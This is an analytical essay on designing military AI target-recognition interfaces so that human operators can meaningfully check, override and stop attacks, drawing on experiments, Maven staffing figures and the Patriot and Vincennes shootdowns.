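Whether the operator should judge before seeing the label depends on how often the label is wrong. On the road where 49 of 67 flags were false, an operator would need protection from wrong labels more often than help from right ones. In the military convoy, where 95% of flags were right, judging first would prevent fewer mistakes and lose the benefit of more correct labels. Hiding the label does not make the judgment fully independent, because the operator still knows that the recogniser flagged something. Mixing in some unflagged vehicles would help, but would take more of the operator's time.

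The wording of the label matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased system gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased. A targeting screen could show "long object on truck bed" instead of asking the operator to "confirm missile launcher". The clinical result may not carry over to targeting, but testing it would be inexpensive.

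### How the screen shows confidence

Three of the four E-8C operators said the software needed a confidence rating, and Riegler and colleagues suggested a simple figure such as 0.80. The software already calculated a probability but showed it in a separate optional window, and the operators wanted it next to the label.

Doroftei and colleagues also wanted confidence on the main view, although they found simple confidence badges easier to interpret than hidden numeric fields. Neither work shows that displaying confidence there improves decisions. The first recorded the preferences of four people. The second gives no controlled results, and its proposed measures include the time taken to acknowledge an alert, point a camera and verify a threat, but not how often the operator's verdict was right.

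In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) measured soldiers' decisions in a virtual reality experiment. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In each trial, a simulated soldier walked towards the participant, who had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly or enemy. A box surrounded the figure throughout. In some trials the participant also saw a threat estimate, from 0 for certainly friendly to 100 for certainly enemy, shown as either a filling bar or a row of ten dots.

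The researchers found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, though they had expected both to improve accuracy and the dots to work best. With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly dressed figure an enemy, which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. When the figure started far away, soldiers no longer showed this caution with the dots or the bar. In those trials, about 18% of "enemy" calls were wrong with the plain box, 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar.

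These percentages are uncertain because the sample was small, and the researchers tested the gap between "enemy" and "friendly" errors, not the rise itself. The experiment also rewarded quick decisions, and soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average. Still, the result is a warning, because the soldiers seem to have relied on the simulated estimate most when the figure was far away and the estimate was least accurate.

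Civilian studies have found similar effects. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), confidence scores made people accept high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word in an AI's answer made people agree with it more without making them better at detecting its errors. Another detailed display led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. An operator who studies a breakdown of the recogniser's uncertainty may likewise feel that they have already checked a suspected target.

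These findings do not justify hiding the recogniser's uncertainty. A plain box looks the same whether confidence in the label is 55% or 95%. Rexwinkle and colleagues recommended graded highlighting, in which the marker itself shows the confidence level and changes gradually to avoid distracting the soldier. But gradual change is a poor choice once someone has confirmed a candidate. If new images then cut the score from 0.83 to 0.30, the operator and the commander need an unmistakable alert.

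A useful confidence display would show a few broad levels, based on tests under mission conditions, and the most likely alternative. For the truck, it might show "about 1 in 4 such flags on this road are right; could be a farm vehicle". Two decimal places would suggest a precision that few field tests can support. If operators confirm nearly everything marked "high" without opening the image, they are relying on the display instead of checking the target themselves.

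### Explanations an operator can check

The screen might explain a label by highlighting the part of the image that produced it or by giving reasons in words. Explanations often make people more likely to agree with advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, although in principle they let the operator find a bad reason behind a plausible label.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. But they did not help people catch errors, as participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. Decisions improved overall because most of the advice was right, which is not true of the flags on the road.

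The effect of AI explanations also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual pattern puzzles. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. In a separate experiment, 80 people answered verbal logic questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw AI-written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers, but they still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

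Recognising a truck is more like the visual puzzles than the verbal ones, though it isn't very similar to either. How hard an explanation is to check may be a better guide to whether it will help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

By that standard, an outline around the long shape on the truck's bed is a good explanation, but a fluent sentence describing the vehicle's behaviour as "consistent with launch preparation" gives the operator nothing to inspect. Doroftei and colleagues favour giving a short reason whenever software changes a classification. They report that operators then second-guessed the change less, which is an improvement only if the new classification is right.

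### What each answer does

Confirming should send the candidate to the commander with the evidence and any remaining doubts. It should not select a weapon or open a strike order, because an operator who meant only to identify a launcher would then have taken the first step of an attack.

The operator should also be able to confirm part of a label, such as "truck" without "missile launcher". The 2007 design for the Shadow drone allowed this by identifying targets in stages. The software first checked whether a flash was a reflection or a possible target, and looked for the weapon type only after the operator agreed that it might be a target. At each stage the operator could confirm, reject or enter their own identification, and the buttons stayed grey until the software had finished processing.

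Rejecting a candidate should remove it and stop the recogniser from proposing it again on the same evidence. Otherwise, software that examines each new image separately may flag the same hay truck many times. Suppose the system shows the truck to five operators who don't know one another's answers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming it. The chance that at least one confirms it is 41%. If new evidence justifies reopening the case, the screen should show the earlier rejection and the reason for it.

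Confirming, rejecting and asking for more should take about the same effort. Many designers ask for a written reason only for a rejection, because it departs from the machine's advice. This makes confirming the quickest way to clear the screen. A sudden fall in rejections after this request is added is a sign that operators are avoiding the typing. Having operators pick from a short list of reasons for every answer, including "what I saw apart from the label", would remove the difference in effort.

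### Asking for more information

A second look can greatly increase the share of candidates that are real launchers. On the road, 18 of the recogniser's 67 candidates were real, or 27%. If a second look passed 80% of the real launchers and 10% of the 49 false candidates, about 14 real and 5 false candidates would remain, so about 75% would be real.

The second look also loses about 4 real launchers. After a third look with the same error rates, independent of the other two, 96% of the remaining candidates would be real launchers, but fewer than 12 of the original 20 launchers would be left. Designers should tell commanders about this loss, since a commander who finds out on their own may stop allowing second looks.

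These gains depend on the second look making different mistakes from the first. If it repeats every mistake, all 49 false candidates pass again and the operator learns nothing. More likely, the two looks share some mistakes. Suppose 25 of the 49 are hay trucks that look like launchers in any overhead image, so all 25 pass, while the other 24 pass at the 10% rate. About 27 false candidates then remain beside the 14 real ones, so only 34% of the remaining candidates are real.

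The request should therefore name the kind of evidence wanted. Each kind can reveal some mistakes and repeat others.

| Second look | What it might reveal | How it might repeat the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A different sensor | A colour camera shows straw where radar showed only a long shape | The same software labels both images, or both sensors look from the same angle |
| A later image | The truck stops at a barn and someone unloads it | The load is still covered, or the camera has followed a different truck |
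| Another analyst | The load matches farm vehicles that the first analyst did not know | The second analyst sees the first answer, or has only the same image |
| A database check | The truck makes the same trip every harvest | The entry came from an earlier label by the same recogniser, or is out of date |

The database is the easiest source to misread. If the recogniser wrongly labelled an object last week and the database recorded it as a "suspected launcher", this week's operator may mistake that entry for independent evidence. Each entry should show its source and date.

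Agreement between sources persuades people even when it should not. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) sets out the mathematics. Two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time. If the two sources always make the same mistakes, both are wrong 10% of the time, but an operator who thinks they are independent will trust them as if the figure were 1%.

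Mishra and colleagues tested how people respond to such agreement. Their AI made one judgment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, then gave a combined verdict. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three judgments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate judgments agreed.

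Showing the separate judgments raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but cut overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect came from cases where the two judgments agreed, and participants did not change their decisions when the judgments disagreed. If the same shifts occurred on the road, where only 27% of flags are right, operators' accuracy would fall by about three percentage points.

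The experiment is not a reason to hide a second sensor. The researchers had arranged for agreement between the sensors to carry no information, but agreement between truly independent sensors does. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate judgments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. For targeting, the screen could display "radar and camera disagree; ask for another angle". When the sensors agree, it should show whether the same software interpreted both.

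*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that a single dissenting AI in a panel of advisers partly reduced the pressure to conform, though decisions did not necessarily become more accurate.

Asking another analyst raises the same problem of shared mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, notes that a further review can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI instead of a person. Using an AI as the first reader was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a human first reader, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

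A second analyst should answer before seeing the system's label or the first analyst's verdict. Someone from another unit who knows the region's farm vehicles is more useful than a colleague from the same unit with the same training.

Asking for a second look should be easy. Doroftei and colleagues recommend a single action that points a camera at the selected track, and an evidence bundle that puts the latest image, the movement history and other sensor data in one place. If operators must open three menus and telephone another unit, they will rarely ask. The system also needs a way to report an inconclusive second look. If fog blocks the second camera, the screen should show "unresolved", because failing to find bales is not evidence of a missile.

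### Advice, consent, veto and silence

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways to share the work of identifying targets. The 41 participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had never flown a drone. Each supervised four simulated drones in four five-minute missions, one under each arrangement. The drones photographed soldiers, who then had to be marked as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end the participant chose a route for a convoy, and only one route was free of enemies. The software's labels were about 92% accurate, and the researchers planted two wrong labels in each mission that used them.

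| Arrangement | What the software did | Targets correct | Workload score | Wrong routes out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found soldiers but did not label them | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested a label, which the person then had to select | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | Selected a label and waited for the person to confirm or change it | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | Selected and confirmed a label, which the person could change later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

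Consent produced a better score than advice with less work, and participants rated it the most effective arrangement. Consent and veto had similar scores, but the overall score does not show who caught the software's mistakes. In the results, more participants left wrong labels uncorrected as the software did more, and veto was the worst. The paper's discussion reports the most corrections under consent, which does not quite fit these results, so the comparison between advice and consent is less certain than the poor result for veto.

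Differences in effort may explain part of the pattern. Under advice, participants had to select a label whether or not they agreed. Under consent, they could agree with one click but had to change the selection first if they disagreed. One participant complained that advice was time-consuming because it made them pay more attention to the picture. That extra attention is an advantage when an operator's answer may lead to an attack. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that advice may suit missile strikes and consent may suit reconnaissance.

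The experiment doesn't prove that advice is safer. Participants made more labelling mistakes in total under advice than under consent, and the scores do not distinguish between marking a friendly soldier as an enemy and marking an enemy as friendly. The researchers also excluded six people with unusual trust scores or numbers of manual photographs, and they may have been the most likely to trust the drones too much or too little. "Veto" in this experiment was weaker than a veto with a countdown, because the person could correct the software only after it had acted.

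A veto with a countdown suits cases like the missile approaching a ship, and it reduces routine work. But an operator may be silent because they have lost the connection, are handling another candidate or are looking at a frozen screen, and the attack then goes ahead without review. If the system required consent, the same silence would instead delay an attack that may have been lawful and urgent.

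An evaluator of a poorly designed veto system may find that it kept acting while the operator's link was down. In a poorly designed consent system, the evaluator may instead find dozens of confirmations in the same minute, perhaps from a "confirm all" button, which lets an operator approve candidates without opening them.

For ground targets, nothing should happen by default if the analyst doesn't answer. The system should record "no answer" and keep the candidate open until its image is too old to rely on. It can then ask for a new image or pass the candidate to another analyst. It should not count silence as a rejection either, or developers may later train the recogniser on a judgment nobody made.

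The operator must also know whether the system needs consent to engage or will engage unless vetoed. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, as quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls for interfaces that clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Messages such as "No further action unless you confirm" and "engaging in 20 seconds unless you stop it" would do this. A small icon would not be enough if the same screen can switch between consent and veto, because an operator who thinks the system is waiting may decide to wait as well.

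### Checklists that block an attack

Some systems add a check after identification. Canada's Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement is a decision aid that prevents a weapon's release until all the required steps are complete. Its developers described it in IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine (2022). Its rules come from the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and standard procedures. Before a person decides on a proposed strike, the software also provides advice on whether the strike follows those rules.

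The developers tested it in an international exercise in which one operator controlled uncrewed systems in the air, on the ground, at sea and under water. Military participants named it among the top three strengths of the combined command system and called it the "most trustworthy" of the new technologies. They also said it took a lot of stress off the operator.

A blocking checklist has a clear advantage over training or a written procedure because it keeps hurried operators from skipping steps and makes every crew follow the same order. But the participants' praise does not show how many wrong targets the checklist would catch. Software can check that someone completed the identification step, but not that the identification was right. If the crew accepts a hay truck as a launcher, every later step, including the proportionality judgment, will be based on that mistake.

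The operator may also come to treat the software's legal advice as another label to confirm. An operator who feels less stress because the system has "verified" a strike may think more clearly, or may stop worrying about a target that deserved more doubt. Cognitive forcing has had mixed results, so a mandatory step may not always produce careful thought.

A better checklist requires evidence at each step instead of a tick. The identification step might require a second source, with its time and origin, and the civilian-harm step might require a recent image of the surroundings. "Unknown" should be a valid answer that pauses the process and requests more information. Completing the list should allow the commander to decide but should not release the weapon automatically. Any bypass should require a named person and a reason.

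Evaluators can look for boxes ticked within a second of each other, or the same sentence pasted into the records of different candidates. They can also enter a hay truck as a test candidate, with an hour-old image and no second source, and check whether the software accepts it.

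## Giving the operator the time and authority to override

An operator with 50 other candidate targets waiting will find a way to confirm one without a second source, even if the system prompts for one every time. Whether operators really check depends on how many candidates arrive, how many people share them, and what happens to someone who refuses to confirm a target. Designers can work out the first two with simple arithmetic before the system enters service.

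### Working out a time budget

A time budget compares the minutes available for each candidate with the minutes a proper check takes. Suppose 20 operators each work one 12-hour shift a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes. They have about 14 minutes for each candidate if the system sends them 1,000 a day, and about 3 if it sends 5,000.

The two totals come from GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which reports that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These are reported system capacities, not counts of targets that people reviewed. The staffing is an assumption for the example.

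If meals, briefings and handovers take 30% of each 12-hour shift, the operators have 10,080 minutes in total left for checking targets. That is about 10 minutes per candidate at the lower total and 2 minutes at the higher. If two people must check every candidate separately, each has about 5 minutes per candidate at the lower total and 1 minute at the higher.

The other half of the budget has to be measured. Testers can time trained operators who have no queue as they assess candidates whose true identity is known. Suppose eight in ten candidates take 5 minutes each, because the image and one other source are enough to decide. The other two take 40 minutes of work each, because the operator has to request another look, compare it with the first and consult someone who knows the area. The table applies the resulting average of 12 minutes to four daily totals, with the 30% deduction.

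| Candidates a day | Minutes available to each, with 20 operators | Operators needed for a 12-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 144 | 2 |
| 267 | 38 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 120 |

The first two totals are from early in the war in Ukraine. Kraus reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to share 70 targets with Ukrainian forces on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These totals include only the targets the corps shared, so its analysts had more to review if they rejected any.

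Daily averages also hide busy periods. If half of a day's 1,000 candidates arrive within three hours, the ten operators on duty have about two and a half minutes for each of them. A day that looks almost adequate in the table then includes three hours nearly as hurried as a day with 5,000 candidates. The busiest period is likely to come when fighting starts and civilians begin to move, so an evaluator should calculate the time available per candidate for the busiest hour as well as for the whole day.

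### Maven's pace and the people behind it

Maven began as a way to relieve overworked analysts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that analysts had typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and he cited "the high cost of human fatigue" (Stanley, 2026). Software that takes analysts straight to the relevant part of a video can leave them more time to judge what it shows.

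CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, has said that before such tools people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a 12-hour shift, that leaves about 22 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to half the shift, it would free more than five hours. A military can use those hours to check each target more carefully or to process more targets, and most of the published figures for Maven describe processing more targets.

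Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely considered the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the earlier one had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders also hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, although the Army may have had many more people in mind.

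The staffing comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it doesn't show how much of the lost labour was checking. Much of it was probably the gathering that Cukor complained about. But if his 3% had held for the Iraq cell, which nobody has shown, its 2,000 people would have done as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, three times the new cell's entire staff.

CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgment. But an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, then came round to it, gave Katrina Manson a less reassuring account. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as candidates appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how many of the candidates were wrong, which he would have had difficulty knowing himself.

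Figures from the war with Iran are harder to convert into minutes of review per target. Manson told Hendrix that, according to US Central Command, AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. In Bateman and Manson, Manson recalls that the command's forces struck about 6,000 targets in the first ten days. Planners may have vetted many of these targets before the war began, so the strike rate does not show how quickly or how well they reviewed them.

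The military responds to such worries by saying that commanders always make the final decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, according to Lyngaas. This response establishes who decides, but not how long that person had or what they could see.

Anna Mysyshyn testified in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not show control (reported by Oliverio). She was speaking to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body whose hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), had already listed the erosion of meaningful human control among its concerns. Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because a commander may make every decision and still have no way of finding out that a candidate target is a hay truck. The Cipher Brief, writing about Ukraine, describes safeguards that exist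 in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review.

An overseer could largely judge whether a given system's operators have the time and authority to override it from four numbers: candidates per shift, operators per shift, the typical length of a check, and the share of candidates rejected. The overseer can ask for these without learning any target's location.

### Patriot, 2003

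Two older air defence cases show what happens when people have only a minute or a few minutes to decide, and a crew that waits may be killed. Official investigators examined both cases in detail.

The US Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that the battery's software had classed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

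The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Had they waited, the board concluded, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had given little attention to false alarms.

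The crew lacked several things that should have supported their doubts. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and did not have a full picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well.

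In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It described the system's operating method as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attack. But Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, many past several batteries. With so many friendly aircraft in view, the system was likely to misclassify at least one, even if such errors were very rare. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

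Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests that forced trust probably led to some of the Patriot shootdowns. People confused by a fast situation may feel they have no choice but to rely on the machine. The British findings fit this, but they also show that much of the pressure to rely on the machine came from earlier decisions by other people, who wrote the criteria, planned the training and sent the battery into position without its radios.

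### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

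The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the recordings of Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft in a civil air corridor, sending a civilian identification code and climbing the whole time, but operators had reported a military code and, in the last moments, a descent. The military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator who queried the airliner's signal had left the query aimed near the airport after the airliner moved on. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident.

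Aegis did not tell the crew what type of aircraft it was tracking. It gave them position, speed, altitude and identification codes, from which they had to work out the type themselves. Later writers sometimes go further than this evidence. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the output. In fact, the crew misread or misreported correct data, then acted on what they believed the data to be. The case is therefore better evidence that people misread displays when they are frightened and have only a few minutes than that they reject a machine's advice.

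The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and considering a way to mark contacts as ascending or descending. An officer on the ship did warn that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

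Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the Airbus, because the crew that shot it down needed to believe the machine's data over their own fears. In both cases, the aircraft's path could have corrected the mistake, but nobody had the job of reading it out from the raw data before the crew fired. Giving one person that job alone would have delayed each crew by a few seconds.

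### What authority to override requires

An operator may have the right to stop an attack but no practical way to do so. They first need a control that works in time. US policy in Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Enemark, requires operator-supervised weapons to let the operator intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button meets this standard only if the operator can see the problem, decide and press it while the system can still respond.

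Suppose a missile takes 40 seconds to reach a truck and must receive any command to divert at least 10 seconds before impact. If the video reaches the operator 2 seconds late and the command takes another 2 seconds to arrive, the operator has 26 seconds to notice a child beside the truck and press the button. The screen should count down to the operator's last chance to divert the missile, not to the impact, and testers should measure the delays on the real communications link.

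In a targeting cell, the point of no return is less visible. An analyst who confirms the truck at noon and has doubts ten minutes later may find that the candidate has already passed to a commander, a planner and then a pilot. Notice of the withdrawal has to reach everyone who received the candidate, and each of them has to acknowledge it. If the analyst has to telephone people to find out who has the file, the deadline for withdrawing it may pass while the button on the screen still looks active.

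Operators also need to know that refusing won't count against them. Pressure not to refuse often comes from reasonable management. Probasco credits part of Maven's success to a general who judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones, which is a sensible way to build software people will use. But if a commander judges a shift by the same measure, every second look counts as a delay, even one that prevents a wrongful attack.

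Commanders can support operators' authority to override by counting the wrong candidate targets that operators catch and by reviewing as many confirmations as rejections. They can also keep good-faith refusals out of performance appraisals. The person who rules on a disputed candidate should not also be responsible for the day's total.

A named person has to hold the authority to override. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out, as Small Wars Journal (2026) notes. A House bill drafted in July, the Office of Rep. Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), is more specific and would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force that involves AI. Listing termination separately is useful because many procedures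 name the person who can start an attack but don't specify who may stop it.

A system can let operators consult a second person about doubts they can't resolve alone. *Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams* (Almirao, da Silva and colleagues, 2007) describes such a design for a team protecting a convoy. Each of three operators would supervise several drones and confirm or reject the targets that the drones' recognisers found. An operator who was unsure could request a new image or ask the mission commander for help with the case. The commander could also request more surveillance or hold the convoy in place.

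The power to stop the convoy is the most valuable part of the design, because it gives everyone more time. However, the commander also oversees the mission's progress and manages the operators' workload, so an operator with a doubt is appealing to someone who may want the case closed quickly. A legal adviser or an intelligence officer outside the mission would be a better choice for a second appeal. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had no direct line even to their own headquarters.

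Finally, the system needs a safe default for when people or equipment fail. In the convoy design, a drone that lost contact with its operator would follow a safety route chosen in advance. When the target is a truck on a road, the safe default is not to attack, but a ship with a missile approaching may have no safe default.

### One operator and several systems

These protections weaken faster than planners tend to expect as the operator's workload grows. Suppose one operator supervises all the drones and checks candidate targets in the order they arrive. Each drone produces a candidate every 20 minutes on average, at random times, and each check takes 4 minutes.

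| Drones | Share of the hour spent checking | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.3 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

The average waits come from a standard queueing formula, s × r / (2 × (1 − r)), where s is the length of a check and r is the share of time spent checking. Going from two drones to four doubles the work but makes candidates wait six times as long. With four drones the operator seems to have 20% of the hour free, and a planner who looked only at that figure might well add another drone. Meanwhile the images in the queue age, and an operator who can see the queue has a reason to cut each check short.

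Research on supervising several machines also supports this, but it does not give a single safe number. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a study in which people directing simulated missiles while answering messages could manage 16 before their performance fell. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit of 17 aircraft. Other studies found a lower limit for drones, which fell further when each vehicle needed more manual control.

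It would be dangerous to copy the figure of sixteen into a staffing plan, because the participants were redirecting missiles, not identifying targets. Under time pressure they also tended to choose a missile that was good enough instead of the best one. That may be acceptable when choosing a missile, but it doesn't follow that a good-enough judgment is acceptable when deciding whether a target is a launcher.

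In another experiment in the review, pilots making airline-style decisions under time pressure were faster but less accurate, because they did not use all the available cues and anchored on the most prominent one. On a targeting screen, the most prominent cue is the recogniser's box. In a third experiment, people managing several tasks at once had an automated aid for diagnosing faults, and about half followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. Those with the most automation were also worse at doing the job by hand afterwards. Just Security warns of a similar loss of skill in military settings. An operator who can no longer identify a vehicle unaided has little basis for questioning the recogniser's label.

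Overload also weakens the other protections. An operator with three countdowns on screen may miss the one that matters. The officer who hears appeals is busiest when everyone else is, so second opinions are slowest when operators most need them.

The convoy design displayed the time since each detection and repeated the alert if an operator was slow to start on one. The display is useful because it shows how old an image is. The repeat alert needs more care because, although it can remind an operator of a forgotten candidate, it also pressures someone in the middle of a difficult check to hurry. The system could instead offer the waiting candidate to another operator and notify the shift leader that the queue is too long.

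### When there is no time for a real check

With 20 operators and a 12-minute check, the team in the first table can handle 840 candidates a day. If the recogniser produces 5,000, the other 4,160 will get a shorter check or none. Unless somebody decides otherwise, operators usually shorten every check to keep up with the queue, even without an order to do so, down to the seconds that officers reported in the Lavender case.

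One remedy is for the military to limit the recogniser to narrower conditions, such as finding launchers but not pickups, in daylight, on certain roads and where a second camera is available. The operator would then have fewer candidates and could check each one more easily. The British board's criticism of Patriot supports this approach, since criteria limited to the weapons Iraq might have fired would have given the software fewer ways to mistake a jet for a missile.

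Raising the threshold also reduces the load. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles on a road, the stricter setting cut the flags from 67 to 22 but raised the number of missed launchers from 2 to 8 out of 20. The same proportional cut would reduce 5,000 candidates to about 1,640, still nearly twice what the team can check. Commanders have to accept openly that more launchers will be missed, or they will ask for the old threshold back in the first difficult week.

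Adding staff is often the right way to give operators more time. Lyngaas reports that the growth in data during the wars of the past two decades created a need for more people to review targets. At 5,000 candidates a day, the team would need 120 operators. If Congress passed the July bill, operators would for five years have to verify every target of an AI-enabled system against a secondary source. If that added 5 minutes to the average check, the team would need 169 operators.

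Extra operators help only if they have the means to check candidate targets. Suppose one aircraft provides all the second looks and can manage six an hour, or 144 a day. If there are 1,000 candidates a day and two in ten need another look, the team will request 200, and 56 will go unanswered no matter how many operators are hired. New operators also need training, because people who have never seen the region's farm vehicles may all confirm the same hay truck as a target.

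If none of these is possible, the remaining option is not to use the recogniser to propose targets for attack, though it can still warn that people are present. Commanders will object that the enemy sets the pace. Kraus quotes General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps, telling Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". They have a point, because a force that checks its targets may miss launchers that a less careful force would have hit, and those launchers may kill people. But the argument applies only to real launchers. On the road where 49 of 67 flags were false, most of the faster force's extra attacks would hit other people's trucks.

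The decision to slow down is hard to make in the middle of a battle, so the military should write a rule for it beforehand. For example, if the typical check takes less than 5 minutes for half an hour, the system might stop sending new candidates until the shift leader restores the checking time or the staff. Candidates still in the queue stay marked as unreviewed, and no commander can attack them based on the system's label. The rule should also name the officer who may suspend it and require that officer to record why.

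## How operators follow or ignore the machine, and what training changes

An operator with plenty of time can still confirm a candidate just because the recogniser flagged it, which is called automation bias. An operator who has seen the recogniser fail may instead reject a correct label without looking, which is called algorithm aversion. Training can reduce one of these mistakes while increasing the other, so an evaluator has to measure both.

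### What an independent check is worth

On the road in the earlier example, the recogniser flagged 18 missile launchers and 49 other vehicles. Suppose an operator checks every candidate against other evidence and accepts 90% of the launchers and 10% of the other vehicles. This operator correctly confirms about 16 launchers and wrongly confirms about 5 other vehicles. A second operator accepts half of all candidates without checking them and judges the rest as accurately as the first operator. The second operator wrongly confirms about 27 other vehicles.

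The table adds two more operators. One rejects half of the candidates without examining them. The other examines all of them, but only in the image that misled the recogniser. As in the earlier example of a second look, 25 of the 49 false candidates are hay trucks that look just like launchers in that image, so this operator accepts all 25. The operator also accepts 10% of the other 24 false candidates and 90% of the real launchers.

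| Operator | Launchers confirmed | Other vehicles confirmed | Confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every candidate against other evidence | 16 | 5 | 77% |
| Accepts half unexamined | 17 | 27 | 39% |
| Rejects half unexamined | 8 | 2 | 77% |
| Examines every candidate in the same image | 16 | 27 | 37% |

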